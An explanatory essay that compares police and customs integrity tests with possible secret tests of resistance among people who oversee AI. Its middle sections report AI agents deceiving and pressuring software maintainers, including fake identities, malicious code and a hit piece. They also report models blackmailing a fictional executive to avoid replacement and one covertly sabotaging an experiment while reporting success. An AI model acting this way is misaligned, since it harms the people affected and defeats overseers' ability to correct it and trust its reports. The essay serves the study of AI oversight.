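# Testing whether AI overseers resist offers and pressure: lessons from police integrity tests

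## What is an integrity test, and who oversees AI?

An integrity test is a staged, secretly monitored situation that gives an official a chance to act wrongly. In one of the simplest, internal investigators at the New York City Police Department (NYPD) stage a road accident after which a driver seems to need medical care and leaves the scene. A patrol officer stays behind with the car and has to list its contents and keep them safe. The investigators have left money or drugs in the car, along with a hidden camera, and they check whether the officer lists everything or steals something. *Preventing Police Corruption* (Newham, 2003) takes this example from a talk by Charles Campisi, then head of the department's Internal Affairs Bureau.

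Police forces have used such tests since the 1970s, and some customs agencies later adopted them. The method might also suit a newer group, the people who check, approve and audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI company may gain a great deal from a favourable decision by one of them, and so, in a sense, may an AI system that is pursuing some goal of its own. Either could offer a reward or make a threat to get that decision. Whether secret tests could reveal who would give in depends on what the tests involve and on the kinds of decisions these people make.

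### The parts of a test

An integrity test creates a new event and observes it, whereas an ordinary corruption investigation looks for evidence of something that has already happened. *Integrity testing*, part of a 2011 inquiry by a committee of the Parliament of Australia, treats simulating an event as the defining feature.

The staged opportunity has to leave the person a real choice. Australia's Attorney-General's Department told the committee that the subject must have an equal opportunity to pass or fail. Serbia's police law requires the situation to be identical to the employee's normal work and forbids the testers to incite an offence (reprinted in the Polish Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *The Anti-Corruption Bulletin*, 2020).

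An integrity testing programme can be public, but the individual tests are secret. The NYPD tells recruits about the tests and shows them videos of officers failing, but an officer should never know whether a current encounter is a test. The department also prefers not to tell officers when they have passed, because it wants them to suspect that any member of the public could be a tester. Poor staging leads to a recognised test, in which the person realises they are being tested and behaves well, which proves little. For this reason, Campisi warned against handing an officer a "lost wallet" full of cash, which he said most officers would be quick to suspect.

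The testers also need a recording, since otherwise a failed test would leave one officer's word against another's. They then score the test. In its chapter of the Polish bulletin, the NYPD distinguishes a criminal failure, which it defines as corruption or serious misconduct, from a procedural failure, in which the officer merely breaks a rule. Keeping money from an arrested person's pocket is a criminal failure, while letting that person's friend take the money is a procedural failure when the rules require the officer to record and store it. To pass a test in which an undercover officer offers a bribe, the tested officer must both refuse the offer and report it.

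Some tests produce no meaningful score. For example, an officer who never notices the cash has shown nothing about their honesty (Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance [DCAF], *Police Integrity Testing*, 2020).

The last part is the consequence, which ranges from extra training to discipline or prosecution. It can also be a reward. The Kenya Revenue Authority gives officers who do well in tests faster promotion and preferential access to high-profile cases, according to *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4.

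Richard Arroyo, a New York officer, lost his job and his pension after a single integrity test. An undercover colleague parked illegally near a fire hydrant and pretended to be drunk. The video shows Arroyo taking $55 from the car's centre console and moving a $20 bill into his left hand. A recorder on the undercover officer then captured him counting out $35. Arroyo later told investigators that he had given back all the money. The department dismissed him in 2017 for the theft and the false statements. In *Matter of Arroyo v O'Neill* (2019), the Appellate Division, First Department, found the penalty shockingly unfair by three votes to two, citing his nearly two decades of service and his wife's cancer. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that ruling in *Matter of Arroyo v O'Neill* (2020), and the dismissal stood.

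### Random or targeted, static or dynamic

A random test is given to people who are not under individual suspicion. It is mainly meant to deter misconduct by making every official think that a test is possible. A targeted test is aimed at a person or group because of a complaint or intelligence. It is mainly meant to settle a suspicion, or in the words of the Attorney-General's Department, to "catch" or "clear" the target.

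For its "random" tests, the NYPD gives priority to the precincts, housing areas and transit districts with the most complaints relative to their staffing. Whichever officer responds to the scene becomes the subject. The department also fits the scenario to the complaints, so a precinct with more allegations of excessive force gets a test involving force. The Australian committee concluded that random and targeted tests lie at two ends of a spectrum. Arroyo's case supports this, because he failed a test that targeted his partner.

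Integrity tests can also be static or dynamic, depending on whether the subject has contact with an undercover agent. U4 gives break-ins and abandoned vehicles as typical settings for static tests, which involve no contact, because officers there are likely to be alone. Baltimore's police commissioner announced tests of both kinds in 2018. Police Magazine reported in *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018) that commanders might plant cash on a park bench, or telephone a police station and test whoever answered. Arroyo's test was dynamic, while the New York car test is close to static because the part that matters begins after the driver has gone.

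This second distinction probably matters more for AI overseers. A static test can show whether someone takes something left lying around. It cannot include an offer or a threat, because somebody has to deliver one, even if only by telephone or message. Any test of resistance to offers and pressure is therefore dynamic, and its main risk is that the agent may push too hard and cause the offence.

### What the term leaves out

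"Integrity test" has several other meanings. Employers use it for questionnaires that try to predict whether an applicant will steal or lie. The foreword to the Polish bulletin distinguishes these psychological tests, which take place openly before hiring, from secret tests of serving officers. U4 cites a survey of border guards and internal affairs units in 27 European Union countries. The survey put background checks, polygraphs, drug tests and checks on personal spending under the same heading as offering officers bribes.

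Only the last of these is an integrity test in the sense used here. A background check examines a person's past, a polygraph records bodily reactions to questions, and lifestyle monitoring compares what officials spend with what they earn. None of these three methods involves giving people a chance to do wrong and observing what they do. They can still be useful alongside a testing programme. The NYPD looks into the debts and lifestyles of officers it drafts into Internal Affairs, though Campisi said it did not use lie detectors because courts would not admit the results.

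Tests of knowledge and skill also differ from integrity tests. *Testing the Integrity of Police Officers* (Mandić and Djordjević, 2016) argued that Serbia should announce its tests in advance and use them to check what officers had learned about integrity. That might be good training, but an official can know every rule and still break it for money. Vigilance tests are easier to confuse with integrity tests because they are often secret too. For example, an inspector may carry a dummy weapon through an airport checkpoint to see whether the screener spots it. Missing the weapon is a mistake, whereas an integrity test would check whether the screener would knowingly let it through for a $500 bribe. The Australian committee heard a broader definition, under which even "mystery shopper" checks on customer service count as integrity tests. The narrower definition is more useful for AI overseers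 because carelessness and corruption need different remedies.

### Where the tests came from

The Knapp Commission investigated police corruption in New York from 1970 to 1972. It learned little from traditional investigative techniques and more from undercover stings, and the NYPD then began regular integrity tests. Two decades later, the Mollen Commission's *Commission Report* (1994) again found serious corruption in the department. The NYPD rebuilt its Internal Affairs Bureau around a proactive approach that included integrity tests. New South Wales and London adopted testing in the 1990s, followed by countries including Romania, Kenya, Hungary and Moldova. Australia and Moldova now also test customs officers.

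### Who oversees AI

An AI overseer is a person whose job includes checking, approving, monitoring, evaluating or auditing an AI system or its developer. The definition excludes the AI models that companies use to monitor other AI models, but includes the employees who read those models' alerts. Overseers fall into four main groups, which control different decisions.

The first is staff at the companies that build or use AI. Many AI systems now work as agents, writing code, running commands and using online accounts with little supervision. An engineer may have to approve a risky command before the agent can run it. A reviewer decides whether code written by an AI goes into a product, and a security analyst decides whether to investigate an alert about a model's behaviour. A few senior staff decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Company staff are closest to the systems, and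 many own shares in the company whose product they are checking.

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour, often before release. Some work for government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, others for non-profits such as METR in the United States. They generally cannot stop a release, but they control the findings, such as whether a model can help an amateur break into a computer network. A company or a government may then act on those findings.

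Auditors and regulators judge the developer as well as the model. An auditor decides whether to confirm that a company has followed the law or its own safety rules. A regulator decides whether to open an investigation, demand documents or seek a penalty. In the European Union, for instance, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

Finally, there are operators, who supervise a system in everyday use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Operators must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Each decision is usually small, such as whether to accept or override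 a ranking, but an operator may make hundreds of them in a week, and often nobody reviews them.

The police comparison fits some of these decisions better than others. An officer who pockets $20 breaks a rule that everybody knows, and an engineer who approves a command that company policy forbids does much the same. An evaluator who softens a finding is harder to judge, because two honest evaluators might word the same finding differently.

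### Four ways to sway an overseer

Suppose an evaluator at a government institute has found that a new model gives real help with cyberattacks. Her report is due on Friday, and somebody wants the finding suppressed.

- Inducement is an offer of something valuable in return for a wrong decision. A manager at the company tells her that a well-paid job is waiting if she leaves the finding out.
- Coercion is a threat of harm unless she makes the wrong decision. The model, which has come across her private messages during testing, threatens to publish them unless she drops the finding.
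- Persuasion works through argument. Over a long conversation the model convinces her that her experiment was unrealistic. The experiment was sound, but she now sincerely believes otherwise and removes the result.
- Deception works through false information. The company sends her altered logs, which seem to show that a faulty tool produced the result, and she removes it in good faith.

The report is equally wrong in each case, but she knows it is wrong only when she has been induced or coerced. If an argument or forged logs mislead her, she may be honest, and the remedy is better evidence, more training or a second reviewer. Her employer would learn very little about those weaknesses from an integrity test, which measures what people do when they can see that a decision is wrong and have a reason to make it anyway.

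Real approaches will often mix the four. A bribe usually comes with an excuse that makes it easier to accept, and a job offer may come with no stated condition, leaving the evaluator to guess what the company hopes for. A fair test would have to make the improper exchange clear enough that anyone who accepted it would know they were doing wrong.

Police integrity tests also cover temptation much better than coercion. The NYPD's published examples involve unattended money, found property, bribe offers and routine duties that an officer might neglect or abuse. None involves a threat against the officer. One reason may be New York's entrapment rules, which Campisi said allow testers to provide an opportunity to commit a crime but not to entice or coerce anyone into it. Decades of police testing therefore offer some guidance on how a person overseeing AI might respond to a bribe, but very little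 on how that person would respond to blackmail.

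## What offers and pressure do AI overseers face?

There are few documented cases of an AI system pressuring a real person who had to approve its work. The two clearest involve software maintainers, who decide which proposed changes go into a shared program. Their job is much like that of a company reviewer who approves AI-written code, though maintainers are often volunteers and have no formal duty to oversee AI. AI companies' influence over the people who check them is easier to document. Most of it is lawful, and it comes through funding, access to models and contract terms.

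### Two maintainers who refused

In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but some acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

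In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one message to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

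The maintainer in AISI's account faced deception, backed by apparent support from people who did not exist. The account mentions no payment or threat, and the maintainer needed good judgement about code more than the strength to turn down money. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI also urged caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the conditions differed from those of public use. Nobody had told the agents to leave the open internet or real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour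 would be elsewhere, or when the agent had recognised that its actions were real.

Outside experts disagreed about how significant it was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasised the set-up: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers had taken unauthorised routes when they looked useful. OpenAI replied that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments.

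Later experiments make it less likely that the set-up alone explains the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer models may do better. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model.

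The second maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, faced an attack on his reputation. He helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, and in February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by an account called MJ Rathbun. An AI agent ran the account using OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools. The agent responded by linking to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

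Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners join the project. He did not give in, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when people had found the story through the agent's post. His estimate is rough and comes from the person under attack, but it suggests that the post did him some damage.

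It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. Its operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent only to "act more professional" after the complaints arrived. In a later post, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The speed of the work supports the first explanation, since the code change, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. But the operator can't be verified, and no outsider has logs of their exchanges with the agent.

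This case is closer to coercion than the AISI case, although the harm came after the decision and without a prior threat. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. Other maintainers who read about the attack may also find it easier to accept the next agent's code than to risk the same treatment.

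### Blackmail in simulations

AI systems have explicitly blackmailed fictional victims in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the main experiment, the model worked as "Alex", an email agent that could read all of the company's messages and send its own without human approval. Its instructions told it to promote American interests. Alex could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle would replace it that day with a model that shared the new goals. It could also learn that Kyle was having an affair.

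Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, 79% for DeepSeek-R1, 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen3-235B. When Anthropic varied the motive, either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals could lead to harmful behaviour by itself. Models that faced neither did not behave harmfully.

The rates are high partly because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. So 96% is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, and Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in a real deployment. But the artificial scenario does not fully explain the results, because when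 Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before acting, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, write that the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They cite its published assessments of later Claude models and its work on teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour. Progress on one scenario doesn't guarantee progress on others, and the same researchers found new failures in their own simulations.

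In one of these, the model was the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company, and the project lead had overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it substituted a file that made the experiment do nothing and reported success. It admitted this only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file. Ten of the other eleven models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, and the eleventh did so in one of 20. Lynch and colleagues caution that they were searching for failures and had tailored the scenario to some of the models, so the rates are not a fair comparison between models.

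The sabotage case suggests a limit to any integrity test of overseers, because an AI system has no need to bribe or threaten an overseer who will not notice what it has done. The blackmail experiments measured how readily models make threats. Because Kyle was fictional, they could not measure how people respond to threats, which an integrity test would need to do.

### How far can AI sway people?

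The evidence on people's responses mostly concerns persuasion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to make hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had that instruction plus a set of psychological tactics to use.

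In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the second, manipulative version, compared with 12.8% after talking to the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rates were about 61% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%. Adding psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Most participants described the manipulative assistants as helpful, and fewer than a third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

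Choices between products seem just as easy to influence. In an experiment with 2,012 people, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% chose a sponsored book in one of the conditions where a chatbot tried to persuade them. In the baseline condition, 22% did, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

These studies compare AI persuasion with little or no persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead compares AI systems with people who had strong incentives to win. Members of the UK public rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers offered the strongest human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

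| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it produced no statistically significant improvement. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, which suggests that much of the advantage came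 from supplying more information faster. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

AI overseers might resist better than the public does, because they usually know more about the question and can often run an experiment to check a claim. In the political conversations, knowledge helped only a little: the AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But knowing about immigration policy is different from having designed the test under discussion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a related criticism, that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on participants in the United States and Britain.

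Overseers may also be more suspicious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect. Evaluators looking for manipulation already expect it, but an operator who uses the same system hundreds of times a week may have stopped thinking about it. Being suspicious of false claims would not be enough, because 95.7% of the chatbot's claims in that study passed the researchers' accuracy threshold.

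Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could influence the people who audit them. None of these experiments tested auditors or paired an argument with an improper offer. They give reason to worry that honest overseers could be persuaded to change their minds, but they do not measure how many overseers would knowingly make a wrong decision for a reward.

### Has an AI system offered an overseer a bribe?

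There seems to be no documented case of such an offer. Bill Hibbard imagined one in his 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, before the systems that might make one existed. In the AISI incident, the nearest thing to an offer was one agent's public messages proposing to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge.

The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because both sides of a successful bribe would have reason to hide it and, until recently, few AI systems had anything to give. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a profitable shop inside an office, and an agent that handles money could in principle offer some to a person. It might also offer to do an overseer's work for them. However, developers and evaluators keep transcripts of many AI agents' actions, so an AI system's offer may be easier to discover than one a manager makes in person.

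Hibbard also warned that people who test AI have conflicts of interest even when nobody makes them an offer, and there is much more evidence for this second concern.

### Company money and its conditions

A conflict of interest exists whenever overseers or their employers stand to gain or lose from the overseers' decisions. Unlike a bribe, it requires no exchange. For example, an evaluator may hope for another contract from the company whose model she is testing. Such a conflict is usually lawful, and she may still report exactly what she finds. These conflicts are far better documented than bribery, partly because there are records of them, such as contracts and funding disclosures. There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI company bribing an evaluator, auditor or regulator.

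One of the best-known conflicts of interest involves FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics created by the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test (Fortune, 2025).

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI was involved. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

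Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know who was paying. A contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised there and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are consistent if the contract only prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, in which case it could have told the mathematicians more than it did.

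One worry was that OpenAI could have trained its model on the answers. Besiroglu replied that the companies had a verbal agreement against this and that OpenAI employees had publicly described the problems as "strongly held out". Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, but said the organisation could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI asked Epoch AI to alter a result. The harm was that outsiders could not take the relationship into account when they judged the score.

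Epoch AI now discloses far more about its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two jobs for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data, and one for Google DeepMind, evaluating a mathematical AI system on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, including nearly $48 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since 2022. Relying mostly on grants and donations should make it easier to turn down a company. Epoch AI also asks whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partner. But it does not publish the value of its contracts with AI companies, so outsiders cannot tell how much money it would lose if one left.

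### Access and the right to publish

A company can influence an evaluator without paying anything, because it controls the model and the internal documents that the evaluator needs. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of an internal Anthropic report for the evaluator METR. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and to redact any part of it.

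Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence that the company did not suppress that review, but weaker evidence about the effect of vetoes in general. If a company blocks a review completely, the public may never learn that it existed. An evaluator who expects a veto might also soften a criticism before the company sees it, leaving nothing to redact.

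Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later work, and a separate agreement with METR in September 2026 was considerably more generous. Anthropic wrote that METR would have wide-ranging access to transcripts and employees while investigating several security incidents, and that employees would have permission to share confidential information. METR therefore gained much better evidence, but it could extend the eight-week investigation only with the agreement of Anthropic, the company it was investigating.

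Government evaluators depend on cooperation too. AISI could switch off the developers' filters because it was a trusted testing partner. It published its report on the July incident even though the report was embarrassing for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that the need for access did not silence it. eWeek reported that Anthropic later kept its newest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing. The order of events does not show retaliation, and Anthropic may well have had security reasons, since it had already paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Still, other evaluators can see from the episode that a company can withdraw access. An evaluator with no other source of models to test might take that into account even if nobody makes a threat.

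### Jobs, shares and exit agreements

Personal incentives are harder to trace to a particular decision. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may gain if a model goes on sale this month instead of next, and an outside evaluator may hope to work for the company one day. The field is also small enough that evaluators and company staff often work together, so an evaluator may have to criticise colleagues. One AISI researcher, for example, co-wrote both the institute's investigation of Mythos 5 and the study by Lynch and colleagues, which appeared on Anthropic's research blog. This is not improper, and both papers openly describe failures in Anthropic's models.

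The clearest documented use of shares as leverage involved departing staff at OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked them to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken such shares back from anyone, and he apologised for the provision. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the provision and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

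Under this arrangement, people who stayed silent would keep their shares and those who refused might lose them. This explicit condition distinguished it from an ordinary conflict of interest and made it resemble both an inducement and a threat. But the company was asking people to stay silent after they left, which is different from asking a serving overseer to approve an unsafe model. An employee who expected to sign such an agreement might have raised fewer objections while still employed, though the reporting did not establish that anyone did.

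## How do police and customs agencies run integrity tests?

Testing how an evaluator would respond to an improper job offer requires staging one that she believes is real. Police internal investigators have decades of practice at staging temptations, and most of their work comes before the tested officer arrives. Much of the law on testing concerns the investigators themselves, because they could abuse a secret power to tempt people.

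The NYPD's Internal Affairs Bureau is the main example here because Campisi described its methods in unusual detail. His account, recorded by Newham, dates from 2003, and he ran the programme himself, so outside reviews of the bureau are a useful check on what he said.

### Choosing a target and a scenario

Campisi's first argument for testing was that complaints miss some corruption, since neither side of a bribe wants to report it and a theft from a crime scene may have no witness. So the bureau analysed complaints and other information to find officers or units with a pattern of trouble, then worked out how they seemed to operate before designing a test. It also aimed to test every precinct at least once a year.

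An internal rulebook governs the choice of scenario. According to Mandić and Djordjević, investigators must collect all the information before they write a scenario. The scenario should reflect the suspected misconduct and be as simple as possible while remaining plausible to police officers.

The Commission to Combat Police Corruption, New York's outside monitor for police corruption, reviewed a sample of integrity tests from 1998 and 1999. It concluded in its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) that some of the targeted tests did not fit the allegations well enough. Passing such a test can be meaningless, because an officer suspected of selling confidential information might still hand in all of a stranger's money.

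### Three New York scenarios

The staged accident is among the easiest tests to run because it needs no suspect and little preparation. The officer has to list the contents of an injured driver's car as part of their ordinary duties, and investigators can compare that list with what they left in the car. Campisi said such tests helped establish a baseline for officers' conduct in each precinct.

In the second scenario, another random test, investigators started from a map and from complaints suggesting that officers in one precinct were stealing property in the area around a hospital. They filled a carrier bag with a local newspaper, a book that looked half read, shopping coupons and cash. An undercover officer dressed as a nurse, with a specially made identity tag, then gave the bag to an officer passing the hospital. She acted as if someone had just left it behind and she wanted the police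 to keep it safe.

This test resembles the "lost wallet" test that Campisi warned against, since in both a stranger hands over cash. But in this one, the nurse has an obvious reason to give lost property to the police, and the newspaper and coupons suggest an ordinary owner.

The third scenario took weeks and targeted particular officers. The bureau rented a flat and moved in two undercover officers posing as a married couple. They came and went so that the neighbours would take them for new tenants and confirm the story if a suspicious officer asked. The couple then staged several domestic disputes that the responding officers could calm quickly. These early visits were meant to make the flat and the couple familiar, not to test the officers.

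On the last call, the officers found that the man had apparently assaulted the woman and fled. She made an excuse and left an officer alone in the flat, with cash or valuables lying around and a hidden camera running. Campisi said operations like this tended to be very successful.

All three scenarios test whether an officer will steal when nobody seems to be watching, and none includes an offer. Traffic police tests come closer to including one. In Bulgaria in 2005, testers in rented cars drove 12 to 15 km/h over the limit, pretended to talk on the phone or took off their seat belts as they approached a patrol, and followed a script once the officers stopped them. In the Romanian version, described in the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's bulletin, the tester waits for the officer to act first. If the officer shows that he is open to a reward, the tester lets him name what he wants and how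 much, and then hands it over.

The Romanian procedure is careful, but it mainly catches people who ask for something. An evaluator who would never ask an AI company for anything might still accept a job if a manager offered one, and only a test in which the tester makes the offer could reveal that.

Tests of resistance to pressure are harder to find. City Journal's *Good Cops* describes a New York programme called Force-Related Integrity Testing, which checked whether officers would lose their temper. Such tests apply a kind of pressure, but losing one's temper with a rude stranger is different from giving in to a threat. In Hungary, a test of coercion would be very difficult to run because a government decree forbids intimidating test methods.

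### Alpha, beta and gamma

New York classed its tests by complexity, from alpha (the least complex) through beta to gamma (the most complex). Campisi did not say which level each scenario belonged to, but the rented flat was presumably a gamma test and the staged accident a simpler one.

In 1996, 36% of targeted tests were gamma, compared with 3% of random ones, according to figures cited by U4. Investigators who have a suspect can study that officer's habits and design the scenario around them. A random test has to work on whichever officer turns up, so investigators can't tailor it as closely, and spending weeks preparing a flat makes little sense when that officer is probably honest. The accounting firm KPMG, which reviewed the programme for the monitoring commission that year, concluded that realistic random scenarios were inherently difficult to create.

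KPMG looked at 355 random tests and 45 targeted ones. If the percentages describe the same tests, about 11 of the random tests and 16 of the targeted ones were gamma tests. The bureau would then have run more of these elaborate tests in the targeted programme, even though the random programme was nearly eight times as large.

Officers in simple, random tests were less likely to notice the bait and more likely to see through the staging, especially when the bureau reused it. By the late 1990s, the Commission to Combat Police Corruption judged that the random scenarios had become too routine and that officers might recognise them. The department replied that its tests were realistic, and that even easily identifiable tests were a meaningful deterrent. Such tests may deter misconduct, but they can't measure honesty if officers recognise them.

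### Staging and recording the test

Before a test, the bureau's officers visited the site at different times of day to learn who might see the test, when to run it and, above all, whether plain-clothes police were working nearby. The undercover officers, known as "ghosts", and the colleagues who protected them had to match the neighbourhood in ethnicity and dress. An acting teacher coached them. The bureau valued people who spoke other languages or could put on an accent, and Campisi recalled one officer who had used a thick Jamaican accent to catch many fellow officers.

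The bureau had trouble keeping skilled testers. It drafted officers for two-year terms, and when the monitoring commission interviewed about 40 former members, many said they had at first feared being called a "rat". They also earned less overtime at the bureau. Most thought well of the work when they left, but they had looked forward to leaving. The commission recommended a minimum term of three years, but the department had not adopted this by early 2001.

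The bureau always told prosecutors about its tests. The prosecutors advised on how to avoid entrapment and helped keep the tests secret. Sometimes the police arrested the undercover officer along with the suspect, then held and charged them both, so that the suspect would not realise that a colleague had caught him.

Other countries prepare in similar ways. Romanian testers write at least two versions of each scenario in case the first fails, and they collect money, identity cards and driving licences as props. In Czechia, two to seven officers prepare, run and evaluate each test, and they must record it on video and audio.

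New York's recordings were less reliable. The monitoring commission found that equipment often failed and that investigators sometimes did not try to record. The department answered that recording was not always feasible. Still, a good recording can be valuable evidence. Richard Arroyo, the officer who took $20 from an apparently drunk driver, told investigators that he had not counted the money inside the car, but the video showed him doing so. According to the Appellate Division, First Department, he pleaded guilty to the theft and contested only the charge of making false statements.

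### Scoring and follow-up

Scorers have to decide whether a test took place. Hungary's National Protective Service, the police body that runs the country's tests, counts a test as successful only if the tester and the tested person made contact. The service generally repeats a test if a shift changed or the officer took no interest in the staged situation.

Agencies differ on what counts as passing or failing. Bulgaria sorted the results of its 2005 traffic tests into four groups: officers who took money or other benefits, officers who did their duty, officers who failed to act on obvious violations, and officers who noticed the violation but "forgave" it. In Romania, the test ends if the officer accepts the driver's excuse and gives only a warning. New York also has a category for commanders who fail to supervise their officers. An agency that tested AI overseers would likewise have to decide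 whether an evaluator that softens a finding has failed.

In Czechia, the department that runs a test does not evaluate it. Mandić and Djordjević approve of this separation because it allows a more objective assessment. Testers who have spent weeks on an operation may want it to produce a result.

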